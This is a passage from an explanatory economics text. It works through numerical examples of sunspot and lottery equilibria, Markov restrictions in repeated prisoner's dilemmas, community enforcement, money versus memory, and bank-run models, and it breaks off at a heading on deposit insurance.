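The averaging argument needs goods that people can divide. Shell and Wright (1993), in *Indivisibilities, lotteries, and sunspot equilibria*, start with about the simplest economy with an indivisible good. Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of a concert ticket and have nothing else to trade. Each needs a whole ticket to get in, but at any price each can afford only half of one, so neither can go. The only equilibrium without sunspots leaves the seat empty.

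Ana and Ben can use a fair coin to decide who goes to the concert. Before the toss, Ana agrees to give Ben her half of the ticket if the coin lands tails, in exchange for his half if it lands heads. If the concert is worth 1 to each of them, both expect ½ instead of 0. The loser gets nothing, but would have got nothing without the coin too, so the coin is an improvement ex post as well as ex ante.

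Averaging can't improve on this arrangement, because the average of a seat and no seat is half a seat, which is of no use to anyone. Giving Ana the ticket for certain would also be efficient, but Ben would get nothing. Prescott and Shell observe that sunspots often lead to unequal outcomes for identical people in convex economies, but can give identical people identical chances when goods are indivisible.

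Shell and Wright also found that once Ana and Ben can trade on the coin, leaving the seat empty is no longer an equilibrium. Each can afford the ticket on one side of the coin, so each will buy it. A modeller who keeps only equilibria that ignore the coin would therefore be left with none. In a convex economy, by contrast, every equilibrium without sunspots remains an equilibrium when people can trade on sunspots.

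### Work for half of the people

Most jobs are harder to divide than goods such as bread. In *Indivisible labor, lotteries and equilibrium* (1988), the economist Richard Rogerson studied an economy of identical people who each work either a full shift or not at all. He showed that the best allocations use lotteries to determine who works and what people consume.

Suppose a worker produces 1 unit of a good, and a person who eats c units gets utility ln(c), minus 2 if she works. Someone on her own has to work, because otherwise she eats nothing. Without sunspots, everyone therefore works and eats 1 unit, for a utility of ln 1 − 2 = −2.

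Now suppose that a sunspot assigns half of the people to work, and that everyone shares the output equally. Each person eats half a good and has a 50% chance of working, so expected utility is ln ½ − ½ × 2 = −1.69. People give up half of their food, which costs them 0.69, and avoid half of the work, which is worth 1. If a share m of people work, expected utility is ln m − 2m, and this is highest when m is exactly one half:

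| Share who work | Food per person | Expected utility | Utility if drawn to work | Utility if not drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | – |
| 75% | 0.75 | −1.79 | −2.29 | −0.29 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.69 | −2.69 | −0.69 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −1.89 | −3.39 | −1.39 |

Naming the workers in advance would give the population the same output and rest, but someone who knew she was on the list would get −2.69 for certain, so she would rather work for herself and get −2. People agree to the plan because they don't yet know who will work.

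Half-days would give everyone the same −1.69 without a gamble if half a day's work reduced utility half as much as a full day's. If the last hours of the day are the most tiring, a half-day reduces utility by less than half as much, and half-days for everyone are better than the lottery. An employer who finds a way to split the job may therefore do more good than any sunspot. The lottery is useful when the job can't be split, or when starting and stopping wastes too much time.

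Shell and Wright's version of this economy has a firm with diminishing returns, and in its ordinary equilibrium some people may work while others live on their share of the profits. No allocation without randomness Pareto-improves on that equilibrium, but the lottery still raises expected utility, except in special cases, such as when a fixed amount of extra consumption always makes up for working.

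### The people who lose the draw

Ex post, the lottery leaves half of the people at −2.69, which is 0.69 worse than if everybody had worked, and the other half at −0.69, which is 1.31 better. Neither arrangement is a Pareto improvement on the other by the ex post standard, but by the ex ante standard a rule against the lottery makes everyone worse off.

The ex ante standard is easier to defend here than in Cass and Shell's economy, because the workers are all alive before the draw and each would choose to take part, whereas nobody could have asked the man born after the sunspots whether he accepted the gamble. A worker who accepted known odds can regret the result, but she can't complain that others imposed the gamble on her. This defence is weaker if she misunderstood the odds or would have lost her livelihood by refusing.

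Repeating the draw also brings the two standards closer together. Over 100 independent draws, a person who works 60 times averages −1.89 per period, which is better than working every time. She would have to work at least 66 times to do worse than −2, and fewer than one person in a thousand would be that unlucky. People who live long enough could also take turns, and then they wouldn't need the sunspot.

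The harder problem is that a person picked to work may refuse. She makes 1 unit of food and hands over half. If she leaves the arrangement and keeps all she makes, her utility is −2 instead of −2.69. If she can stay at home and still collect her share of the food, it is −0.69. So the lottery needs an enforceable contract or some later penalty. Suppose that anyone who breaks the arrangement has to work for herself from then on. Keeping all her food gains her 0.69 now but loses her 0.31 on average in every later period, so she does better to share it if she expects the arrangement to last at least three more periods. If she can collect food without working, she has to expect at least seven.

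People also have to believe that the draw is fair. In one model of lotteries, an auctioneer both sets the prices and draws the winners. Garratt, Keister and colleagues (2002), in *Equilibrium Prices When the Sunspot Variable Is Continuous*, doubt that such an auctioneer would be credible, and note that Plato's *Republic* recommends a rigged lottery for the right to have children. A sunspot is safer because everyone can see it and nobody in the economy controls it. Garratt and colleagues cite illegal numbers betting in New York, where organisers won people's trust by taking the winning number from publicly known numbers, such as the total amount wagered at a racetrack.

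### A market that runs the lottery

Shell and Wright show that ordinary competitive markets can produce Rogerson's lottery without anyone assigning the work centrally, provided people can trade contracts for goods to be delivered only if a particular sunspot occurs.

Suppose the sunspot in the example above is a fair coin. Before the toss, people trade four things: food if heads, food if tails, a day's work if heads and a day's work if tails. Each costs 1 token per unit. A person who sells her work for heads receives 1 token and buys half a good for heads and half a good for tails. Her expected utility is −1.69. If she sold her work for both outcomes, she could eat 1 good for certain, but she would always have to work, and her utility would be −2. If she sold no work, she would have nothing to eat. So everyone sells work for just one outcome and doesn't mind which. If half of the people choose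 heads and half choose tails, there is exactly enough food either way.

In Rogerson's scheme each person has a separate lottery. This works in a huge population, where almost exactly half will be drawn to work. If two people toss separate coins, there is a 25% chance that neither works and both go hungry. The shared coin prevents this because one of them works on heads and the other on tails, so it coordinates people as well as randomising. If the best share of workers were a third, Shell and Wright's method would need three equally likely signals, with a different third of the people working on each.

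The economists Edward Prescott and Robert Townsend proposed a different kind of market, in which people buy chances directly, such as "one car with probability one third". In a sunspot market, a buyer instead buys one car to be delivered if the third of three equally likely signals appears. Garratt, Keister and colleagues prove that the two kinds of market lead to the same allocations if the sunspot is continuous, like a spinner that can stop anywhere on a circle, so that for every probability there is an event that occurs with that probability.

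The difficulty in the proof is that sunspot prices could vary around the circle, whereas a one-third chance has a single price in a lottery market. But a buyer doesn't care which third of the circle wins her the car. If she could pay less by rotating her whole plan around the circle, she would do so and spend the savings on something else. In equilibrium, then, she must already have the cheapest rotation, and it would cost her at least as much at average prices. The proof uses this to show that prices that are the same around the whole circle support the same allocation.

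The equivalence can fail when the random device is coarser. Suppose Ana owns a tenth of the concert ticket and Ben owns nine tenths. With a fair coin, Shell and Wright's equations allow an equilibrium in which the ticket costs 0.1 on heads and 0.9 on tails. Ana can just afford the ticket on heads. Ben can't afford it on both heads and tails, so he buys it on tails, and each has a one-half chance of going to the concert. With a continuous spinner, Ana's chance falls to a tenth and Ben's rises to nine tenths. Garratt and Keister find that the sunspot equilibria that survive when people get finer ways to randomise are the lottery equilibria.

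A regulator who allowed only coin tosses would therefore help Ana at Ben's expense. Garratt, Keister and Shell (2004) find in *Comparing Sunspot Equilibrium and Lottery Equilibrium Allocations* that, in economies with perfect markets, restricting randomisation can't be a Pareto improvement but usually redistributes resources. In some of their examples, it has the same effect as taxing some people and paying others. A government might want that redistribution, but its reason for the restriction would then be fairness, and it wouldn't need to claim that outcomes which depend on sunspots are unsound.

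### Insurance when people can lie

Randomness can also help when people know things that others can't check. *Lotteries, Sunspots, and Incentive Constraints* (Kehoe, Levine and Prescott, 2002) begins with households that each have an equal chance of a good or a bad harvest. Ideally they would agree beforehand to share everything equally. But if each household alone knows the size of its harvest, one with a good crop would hide part of it and claim the insurance payment. The contract has to make honesty worthwhile, and a random payment can sometimes do this with fewer resources than a fixed one.

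Whether random payments help deter false claims of a bad harvest depends on whether liars or honest claimants mind the risk more. A household that lies about a good harvest is richer than one that honestly reports a bad harvest, and people usually seem to mind a gamble of a given size less as they get richer. If so, a random payment hurts honest claimants more than liars, which is presumably why Kehoe and colleagues find that nobody uses lotteries in equilibrium when preferences are like this and goods are divisible. A ban on sunspot contracts would then not reduce welfare. With the opposite preferences, they construct an example in which people use lotteries and sunspots can implement them. Lottery and sunspot markets are again equivalent in their model, which has very many households.

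These contracts have to forbid later trade. If a lucky household could claim an insurance payment in one good and then swap it for another, it would again have a reason to lie. Kehoe and colleagues compare this restriction to ordinary insurance policies that pay only for rebuilding a house on the same site.

### Trading on the chance of a disaster

The markets described so far either make the sunspot irrelevant, as they do when goods are divisible and everyone can trade, or let people benefit from it. *Trading on Sunspots*, by Jovanovic and Tsyrennikov, finds that markets can also eliminate some bad equilibria. Its model has several equilibria that everyone ranks in the same order, like those of Ana and Ben's joint project, and a sunspot can lead people to a disaster. Adding assets that pay out depending on the sunspot removes the equilibria in which disasters are very likely and raises welfare.

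This happens because the assets people hold affect how much they produce. If a disaster is likely enough, people choose portfolios that give them a reason to produce less. They then face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by holding back even though everyone would gain if nobody did. High output is no longer an equilibrium, so people can't reasonably expect it when the signal is good, and the pattern of rare prosperity and frequent disaster cannot be sustained. Jovanovic and Tsyrennikov derive an upper limit on how likely a disaster can be.

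People gain only if they move to an equilibrium with fewer disasters, since losing the good days would not by itself help them. If they do move, a government that banned bets on irrelevant events, hoping to make the economy depend only on fundamentals, would bring back the worst sunspot equilibria.

### Do people follow sunspots?

This matters only if people coordinate on irrelevant signals, and laboratory experiments suggest that they do so only under some conditions. Ramon Marimon, Stephen Spear and Shyam Sunder ran small economies of overlapping generations for their 1993 paper *Expectationally Driven Market Volatility*. Expectations alone produced price cycles, but only after the subjects had learned a real cycle from a series of real shocks.

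In *Sunspots in the Laboratory* (2005), John Duffy and Eric Fisher found that random public announcements affected call markets, which collect bids and offers and then clear them all at one price. The announcements did not always matter in a double auction, where traders see one another's bids and offers as they arrive and can respond to those instead. Subjects also needed a shared understanding of what the announcements meant. The work contracts in the labour example supply that understanding by specifying which side of the coin obliges the seller to work.

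## Cooperation between strangers that rests on expectation

A sunspot affects behaviour only because people expect one another to respond to it. A person's past conduct can work the same way. Suppose Ana cheated Ben last week, and this does not change what either can gain or lose from now on. Ben may still refuse to deal with her, and if she had expected that, she might not have cheated. Game theory has its own fundamentals-only rule, which excludes behaviour like Ben's. It admits only Markov perfect equilibria, in which people respond to the past only if it affects present or future payoffs.

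Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, give a general definition. They sort all possible histories into groups and require each person to act the same way after every history in a group. They use the coarsest grouping in which nobody has a reason to distinguish between histories in the same group, as long as everyone else ignores the difference too. In a fishery, people could respond to the number of fish left, because it affects what they can catch, but not to who caught the rest. The strategies must also be an equilibrium after every possible history, which excludes threats that nobody would carry out.

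Maskin and Tirole use the term "bootstrapping" for the excluded behaviour, where each person responds to something only because others do. McCallum excluded yesterday's price from the price equation for much the same reason.

### A threat that depends on memory

Suppose Ana and Ben trade with each other in every round, and each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Ana's payoff comes first:

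| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Ana gets more by defecting whatever Ben does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true of Ben. If they play only once, both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose that after each round Ana and Ben play another with probability δ, the discount factor. Nothing they do changes the payoffs in later rounds, so under the Markov rule they can't respond to each other's past conduct. Ben will treat Ana the same tomorrow whatever she does today, so she loses nothing by defecting. The only equilibrium the rule admits is therefore permanent defection, which gives each of them 1 a round.

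Without the rule, both could follow a strategy called grim: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. If Ben follows it and Ana always cooperates, she expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If she defects, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least ½. At exactly ½, Ana expects one more round on average, so she would gain 2 today by defecting and expect to lose 2 later. The threat is credible because once each expects the other to defect, defecting is the best either can do.

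If δ is 0.75, the game lasts four rounds on average, so cooperation is worth 12 to each player and defection 4. Cooperation is also better ex post, because each player gets 3 a round instead of 1 however long the game lasts. A fundamentals-only rule couldn't choose between the good and bad equilibria in Ana and Ben's joint project, but here it selects the equilibrium that is worse for both players.

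A tiny change in payoffs can reverse this result. Suppose that a defection leaves some bad feeling, so that cooperating afterwards is worth 2.999 instead of 3. Past conduct now affects payoffs, so grim satisfies the Markov rule. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that small changes like this can make their restriction ineffective. They respond that "minor causes should have minor effects", and keep only equilibria close to the Markov equilibria of the original game. This excludes grim again, because a difference of 0.001 would decide whether people cooperate. But grim is now excluded because the effect is out of proportion to its cause, which has no bearing on whether Ana and Ben are better off.

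### Punishment by people who never met the cheat

Many people trade with strangers whom they will never knowingly meet again, so they can't punish someone who cheats them. The economist Michihiro Kandori studied this problem in his 1992 paper *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*. According to a summary on the blog yyasuda (2005), one of his main results is that a community can sustain cooperation even when each person knows only what has happened to her. Anyone who meets a defector defects against everyone from then on, which makes their partners defect too, and the punishment eventually reaches the first defector.

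Suppose four people are paired at random each round and face the payoffs above. Ana defects against Ben in the first round. In the second, there is a one-third chance that they meet again and get 1 each. Otherwise, each of them meets one of the other two, gets 5 by defecting, and turns that person into a defector. Everyone then gets 1 forever. Ana's expected payoff is higher if she cooperates, provided δ is at least about 0.69. This threshold is higher than the 0.5 for a fixed partner because she may get to cheat a second person before the punishment reaches her.

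Ben also has to be willing to pass the punishment on, even though this spreads defection among people he might have cooperated with. With these payoffs he is willing, because he gets 1 or 2 more by defecting straight away and, since Ana is defecting too, cooperating would delay the collapse only briefly.

Gioffré and Tampieri note that contagion works when defections cause significant losses to those who cooperate. In 1994 Glenn Ellison showed that people who are patient enough can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the gains and losses. His first proof used a public random signal, which is effectively a sunspot, and he then showed that cooperation didn't require it.

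Simple contagion is also harsh, because if one of the four people defects by mistake, all of them will be defecting after another round and a half on average. Ellison constructed equilibria that survive occasional mistakes. Kandori also showed that if people carry labels, such as "in good standing", that are updated systematically, a stranger can punish the right person at once and the community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome.

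### Money as a record of past conduct

A label is a short record of what someone has done, and money can also be such a record. In *Money is Memory* (1998), the economist Narayana Kocherlakota compares economies that have money with economies that have memory, where each person knows the full history of everyone she has dealt with, directly or indirectly. He proves that any allocation people can achieve with money, they can also achieve with memory.

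In Samuelson's economy, an old person's money is evidence that she gave up a good when she was young. A public ledger could provide the same evidence. Suppose everyone expects each young person to give one good to an old person unless the ledger shows that the old person broke this rule when she was young. A young person who refuses to give will get nothing in old age, so she gives. Everyone eats two goods in each period, as they did with money. In *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, Kocherlakota shows that a record can replace money in this way in three standard kinds of model.

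The converse may fail because money carries less information than a full record. A person with no money may have refused to work, or she may have worked and then had two expenses in a row. A full record would show which happened, but her lack of money does not. The record doesn't always have to be long, though. *Money versus memory* finds that people can achieve the best outcome without money even if they know only what others have very recently done and had the opportunity to do.

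The Markov rule seems to treat the ledger and the money differently. Under Maskin and Tirole's definition, people may always respond to differences in their available actions. Someone with no banknote can't hand one over, so who holds the notes can affect behaviour, and an equilibrium with valued money can pass the test. The ledger changes neither the available actions nor the payoffs, so the rule excludes the gifts that depend on it. The no-bubble test also excluded valued money. Whether a fundamentals-only rule discards this outcome therefore depends on which version of the rule applies and how people keep their records, even though each person's consumption is the same in every case.

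### Cartels, feuds and useless ceremonies

The argument for excluding non-fundamental equilibria is that threats can sustain bad outcomes as well as good ones. According to the folk theorem, if people are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for every feasible set of average payoffs that gives each person at least what she could secure for herself.

In the game above, Ana and Ben can each secure 1 a round by always defecting, so neither averages less than that in any equilibrium. Letting them respond to the past therefore can't make either worse off than under the Markov rule.

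Such cooperation can harm other people, however. Suppose the two players are firms that cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. By the same calculation, they can sustain a cartel if δ is at least ½. Together they make 6 a round instead of 2. Their customers usually lose more than the 4 that the firms gain, because some stop buying at the higher price. A competition authority that prevented each firm from responding to the other's past prices would be enforcing a kind of Markov rule, and most people would be better off.

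People can also be trapped in a norm that harms them. In the joint project at the beginning, Ana and Ben each got 9 if both invested and 3 if both held back. Suppose they repeat the project and everyone also expects each of them to spend 2 a round on a useless ceremony. If either skips it, both hold back in every later round. Each gets 7 a round by taking part, while a player who skips the ceremony gets 9 once and 3 in every round after that. Taking part is therefore worthwhile if 7 ≥ 9 − 6δ, or δ ≥ ⅓. Families can keep up a feud in the same way, by shunning any member who refuses to retaliate.

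The Markov rule would exclude the ceremony, because performing it has no effect on later payoffs. But it would admit both investing and holding back. Ana and Ben gain 2 a round if they keep investing and lose 4 a round if they stop.

### Why economists use the restriction

Maskin and Tirole's practical reasons for the Markov restriction mostly concern its usefulness in research. The restriction often leaves far fewer equilibria, so a model makes sharper predictions. A researcher can study how a firm's factory capacity affects its rivals without considering every threat the firms might make. Markov models also have fewer parameters to estimate, and researchers can test the restriction against data.

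They also give three more philosophical reasons. Markov behaviour is the simplest kind that is consistent with rationality, it ignores past events that no longer affect payoffs, and it prevents insignificant events from having large effects. They claim only that the opposite of bootstrapping is as worthy of study as bootstrapping itself.

These are good reasons to study Markov equilibria, but they don't show that people should be made to play them. If all sellers were equally able to deliver, an online marketplace that deleted a seller's history after every sale would be enforcing the Markov rule, because last week's fraud has no effect on what anyone could gain from a sale today, but it would also remove the sellers' main reason to be honest.

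Ariel Rubinstein, whom Maskin and Tirole quote at length, objected to the claim of simplicity. Suppose two people are bargaining over a sum of money, and one of them plans always to demand half. Even if she demands 60% seventeen times in a row, a modeller who imposes the restriction has to assume that the other person still expects her to demand half next time. The restriction simplifies her behaviour, but it also stops the other person from learning from what she does.

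Maskin and Tirole reply that Rubinstein's example is really about people who don't know each other's preferences. For such cases they recommend a version of Markov equilibrium in which people learn from behaviour. Buyers could then use a seller's history as evidence of whether he is honest by nature, but they still couldn't threaten to abandon a seller whose character they already know. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends entirely on threats of that kind.

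### When people cooperate in repeated games

In laboratory versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two subjects play until a computer ends the game at random, and then each starts again with a new partner. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices.

If people played Markov equilibria, the chance of another round would not affect how often they cooperate. For payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that the cooperation rate in the opening round of the first game is 49% when the chance of another round is about 10%, and 62% when it is about 90%. By the fifteenth game, the rates are 20% and 81%. So people do respond to the chance of another round, but not by much until they have experience.

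People often don't cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. By the seventh game, subjects cooperated in the opening round 49% of the time where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it was not. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that economists are wrong to assume, as they often do, that people will find the best equilibrium available.

One reason is that nobody knows what her partner will do. Suppose Ana thinks that Ben will either follow grim or always defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is how confident she has to be before it is worth following grim herself:

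| Chance of another round | Probability that Ben follows grim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 6% |

The derivation above assumed that Ana was certain about Ben, so a 50% chance of another round was enough. In the experiments, people cooperated at high rates only when they needed little confidence in their partners. When cooperation was an equilibrium but required more than 50% confidence in their partners, they cooperated about as rarely as in a game played once.

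A subject whose last partner opened by cooperating was also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. Two groups with the same payoffs could therefore behave very differently because of whom people happened to meet early on.

Grim, tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) and always defecting together account for most behaviour in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions in which researchers identified strategies. The Markov rule predicts always defecting and excludes the other two because they depend on past moves.

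### Gifts and tokens among strangers

*Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) describes experiments in which subjects alternated between needing help and providing it. Each round, a computer paired them at random and hid their identities. If the provider helped, she got nothing and her partner got 20 points. If she refused, she got 6 and her partner got 4. Helping raised the total from 10 to 20. A provider who helped gave up 6 points, but in the next round she would need help herself and, if helped, would get 20 points instead of 4. Helping was worthwhile if she expected others to do the same and the chance of another round was at least 37.5% (6/16).

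After every round, subjects also saw how the whole group had behaved. In theory, this information was enough to sustain full cooperation, because everyone could stop helping as soon as anyone refused. But subjects helped only 53.3% of the time on average. Bigoni and colleagues report that people cooperated more with a fixed partner than with strangers.

The experimenters then introduced worthless tokens, which subjects could offer in return for help. Full cooperation was already possible, so the tokens couldn't improve on the best outcome, and they could make things worse if someone who needed help had run out of them. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and trust among strangers*, found that subjects used the tokens as money, and that cooperation then stayed stable as groups grew. Kocherlakota's theorem concerns what people can achieve with a good enough record. These subjects had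 such a record, but many still didn't trust strangers to return a favour. The tokens seem to have made it easier to guess what a stranger would do.

In groups without tokens, all help was a gift. In groups with tokens, subjects could still give help for nothing, but almost nobody did. Banning the tokens later might therefore not bring the gifts back.

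## Bank deposits and the expectation that others will not run

A bank lends out most of the money deposited with it and can't repay everyone at once, so a depositor's savings are safe only if most of the others leave theirs in the bank. If she expects them to withdraw, she should try to withdraw first. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, built the standard model of this problem, and Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, later worked through it with simple numbers.

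### What the bank adds

Suppose 100 people each have 1 unit of goods to invest. An investment returns 1 if its owner stops it early and 2 if she leaves it until later. A quarter of the people will need their goods early and have no use for them later, while the rest can wait. Nobody knows in advance which group she will be in. Once she finds out, nobody else can check, so an ordinary insurer couldn't tell real claims from false ones.

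A person who consumes c units has a utility of 1 − 1/c. If she invests on her own, her expected utility is

¼ × (1 − 1/1) + ¾ × (1 − 1/2) = 0.375

Now suppose that a bank owned by its depositors takes in all 100 units and invests them. It promises 1.28 units to anyone who withdraws early and expects to pay 1.813 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 people in need withdraw early, the bank has to stop 32 units of investment (25 × 1.28). The other 68 units grow to 136, which is 1.813 for each of the remaining 75 people. Expected utility is now

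¼ × (1 − 1/1.28) + ¾ × (1 − 1/1.813) = 0.391

This makes depositors as well off as they would be if they invested alone and got 2.6% more in either case. The average payment falls from 1.75 to 1.68 because goods paid out early don't double. Depositors accept the lower average because they get the extra 0.28 when they would otherwise have least. The bank stops at 1.28 because a higher early payment would take more utility from those who wait than it would give to those in need.

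### The tipping point

The bank can't tell who needs her money, so patient depositors can also withdraw early and store what they get. If a share f of all depositors withdraws early, each person who waits receives

2 × (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f)

Waiting is worthwhile as long as this payoff is more than 1.28. The two are equal when 2 − 2.56f = 1.28 − 1.28f, so f = 0.72/1.28, or 56.25%.

| Share who withdraw early | Payment for withdrawing early | Payment for waiting |
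|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| 40% | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| 56.25% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 60% | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The 25 people in need always withdraw, so a patient depositor should withdraw if she expects more than about 31 of the 75 patient depositors to withdraw.

If everyone withdraws, the bank stops all its investments and has 100 units to pay out. The first 78 people in line get 1.28 each, the next gets the remaining 0.16, and the last 21 get nothing. Anyone who waited instead would get nothing, so each person is right to run.

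The average payment in a run is 1, which everyone could have had for certain without a bank, and the patient depositors lose their chance to get 2. Everyone is therefore worse off ex ante than if the bank had never existed. Ex post, about 20 people gain because they needed their goods early and were near enough to the front of the line to get 1.28 instead of 1.

### Which outcome the rule keeps

Neither the calm outcome nor the run involves a sunspot, a past value or a bubble. Both are also determinate. If people expect 27% of depositors to withdraw, only the 25% in need will, and if they expect 97%, everyone will. A fundamentals-only rule therefore admits both outcomes and doesn't determine which one occurs, as in Ana and Ben's joint project.

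The rule does exclude random switching between the two equilibria. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that a run could start because of a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, or even sunspots. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story that a bank is in trouble. Even depositors who know the story is false may withdraw, because they expect other readers to.

The effect of excluding such switching depends on what people do instead. Peck and Shell (2003) point out in *Equilibrium Bank Runs* that nobody would deposit if a run were certain to follow. Without sunspots, then, people either deposit and don't run, with an expected utility of 0.391, or expect a run and keep their goods at home, with an expected utility of 0.375.

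An equilibrium with a small risk of a run can lie between these two. With a utility of 1 − 1/c, having nothing is infinitely bad, so suppose that anyone who loses everything gets 0.2 units from relatives. Expected utility in a run is then about −0.71, and people are better off depositing than not if the chance of a run is below about 1.5%. Excluding the risky equilibrium helps people if they then deposit without running, but hurts them if they stop using banks.

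A regulator could go further and allow only deposits on which a run is impossible. If the bank has to promise a fixed early payment, that payment can't be more than 1, because otherwise the bank would owe more than it could raise if everyone withdrew at once. But a deposit that pays 1 early and 2 later gives people only what they could get on their own, so this regulation would prevent the run by giving up the bank's entire benefit.

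### When the best contract allows a run

A bank might do better if it could pay depositors according to their place in line. Peck and Shell asked whether a run is still possible under the best contract of this kind. Their main example has two depositors, whom we can call Ana and Ben. Ana and Ben each deposit 3 units, and the bank's investments gain 5% if it does not cash them in early. Each depositor has a 50% chance of needing money early, independently of the other, and goods are especially valuable to a depositor in need.

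| | Best contract if nobody panics | Best contract that rules out a run |
|---|---|---|
| First person to withdraw early | 3.1481 | 3.1463 |
| Second person to withdraw early | 2.8519 | 2.8537 |
| One who waits while the other withdraws | 2.9945 | 2.9964 |
| Each, if both wait | 3.1500 | 3.1500 |
| Welfare without a run | 0.27396 | 0.27158 |
| Welfare in a run | 0.00519 | – |

Suppose Ana can wait but expects Ben to withdraw whether he needs the money or not. If she withdraws too, she is equally likely to be first or second in line, so she gets 3 units on average. If she waits, she gets 2.9945. Under the first contract, the higher average is just enough to make up for the risk, so she withdraws, and Ben reasons the same way. The bank could prevent this by paying the first person 0.0018 units less, but that would do less for people who need the money.

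If a sunspot would set off a run with probability s, the first contract is still better as long as

(1 − s) × 0.27396 + s × 0.00519 > 0.27158

which is true if s is below 0.0088, or about one in 113. A regulator who insisted on the second contract when runs were rarer than that would make both depositors worse off ex ante.

The second contract would give up only about 1% of what the bank adds, though, since welfare without any bank is 0.06684 in this example. With fixed promises, depositors lost the whole gain when runs were ruled out. Peck and Shell acknowledge that real banks don't seem to offer contracts that depend on a depositor's place in line. Goldstein and Pauzner, in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, suggest this may be because a bank allowed to pay less in some circumstances could lie about them. If so, the larger loss under fixed promises is more relevant.

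Peck and Shell's result also depends on what depositors know. Edward Green and Ping Lin found that the best contract prevents runs if people know roughly when they arrive. Someone who is probably last in line has no reason to run, because the money left in the bank will earn the higher return and nobody behind her can take it. The person ahead of her can work this out and has no reason to run either, and the same reasoning applies to each person up to the front of the line. Peck and Shell's depositors don't know their place in line, so this reasoning can't start.

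Their calculation also assumes that the chance of a run is the same for every contract that allows one, although they note that a run may be less likely when the temptation to join it is slight. *Bank Runs*, a later analysis of the same problem, confirms that the best contract allows runs if their probability is small enough. It adds that in some cases the bank should offer a more cautious contract as that probability rises.

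### Runs that start below a threshold

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) offer a rival account in which fundamentals determine whether a run occurs. In their model, investments held to maturity succeed with a probability that depends on the state of the economy, and otherwise return nothing. Each depositor receives a slightly different estimate of that state.

A depositor with a terrible estimate withdraws no matter what she expects others to do. Someone with a slightly better estimate knows that many others have probably seen terrible ones and will withdraw, so she withdraws too. That gives someone with a still better estimate a reason to withdraw. The same reasoning works in the other direction, starting from estimates so good that everyone who sees them waits. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that only one equilibrium is left, in which patient depositors withdraw if their estimates are below a threshold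 and wait if their estimates are above it.

A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the threshold does not know how many others have estimates below it. If a quarter of depositors need their money early, she considers every share of withdrawals from 25% to 100% equally likely. The threshold is the point at which waiting and withdrawing are equally good for someone with these beliefs.

Suppose a successful investment returns 2 and, for simplicity, patient depositors care only about the average amount they receive. The thresholds are then:

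| Early payment promised | Waiting is better, if only those in need withdraw, when the chance of success is above | Patient depositors run when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.05 | 53% | 66% |
| 1.10 | 57% | 80% |
| 1.15 | 61% | 95% |

Suppose the bank promises 1.10 and the chance of success is 70%. If all the patient depositors waited, they would get 1.35 on average. But calm is no longer an equilibrium, so they all run, and the average payment is 1. When the chance of success is above 80%, calm is the only equilibrium.

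A fundamentals-only rule would therefore admit this equilibrium, including its panics. Goldstein and Pauzner stress that bad expectations still drive most of these runs, because people withdraw only because they fear that others will. Fundamentals determine when people become afraid, but the investments are usually worth keeping. An outcome can thus depend entirely on fundamentals and still be worse than one that people could have reached with more confidence in each other.

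The bank can make panics rarer by promising a smaller early payment. With Diamond's promise of 1.28, the depositors in this example would run even if success were almost certain. Goldstein and Pauzner show that the best promise is lower than it would be if runs never happened, but still more than 1, provided that it is rarely efficient to stop investments early. The best bank therefore accepts some panics, as Peck and Shell's does. A regulator who required an early payment of 1 would prevent them all, but depositors would lose the insurance.

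There is a single equilibrium only because depositors have slightly different information. If they all see exactly the same estimate, both the calm outcome and the run are possible again over a wide range of conditions.

### Stopping withdrawals

A bank can also prevent a run by limiting how many people may withdraw early. Suppose Diamond's bank announces that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals. Whatever the other depositors do, 68 units will stay invested and a person who waits will get 1.813. Patient depositors therefore have no reason to run, and the bank never has to turn anyone away. By Diamond and Dybvig's formula, any limit from 25 to 56 withdrawals would work, because the bank only has to stop before the tipping point.

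This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many depositors will really need their money. Suppose 60 of the 100 do in a bad year. A limit of 56 still prevents a run but leaves at least four of them with nothing, while a limit of 60 pays everyone in need but is above the tipping point, so a run is possible again. Diamond and Dybvig prove that when the number in need is uncertain, no contract the bank can offer on its own gives depositors the ideal insurance.

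Banks in the United States often suspended withdrawals before deposit insurance, and the public disliked it. Depositors also have to believe that the bank will stop withdrawals in time, which is hard to ensure if the decision is left to the bank.

### Insuring deposits

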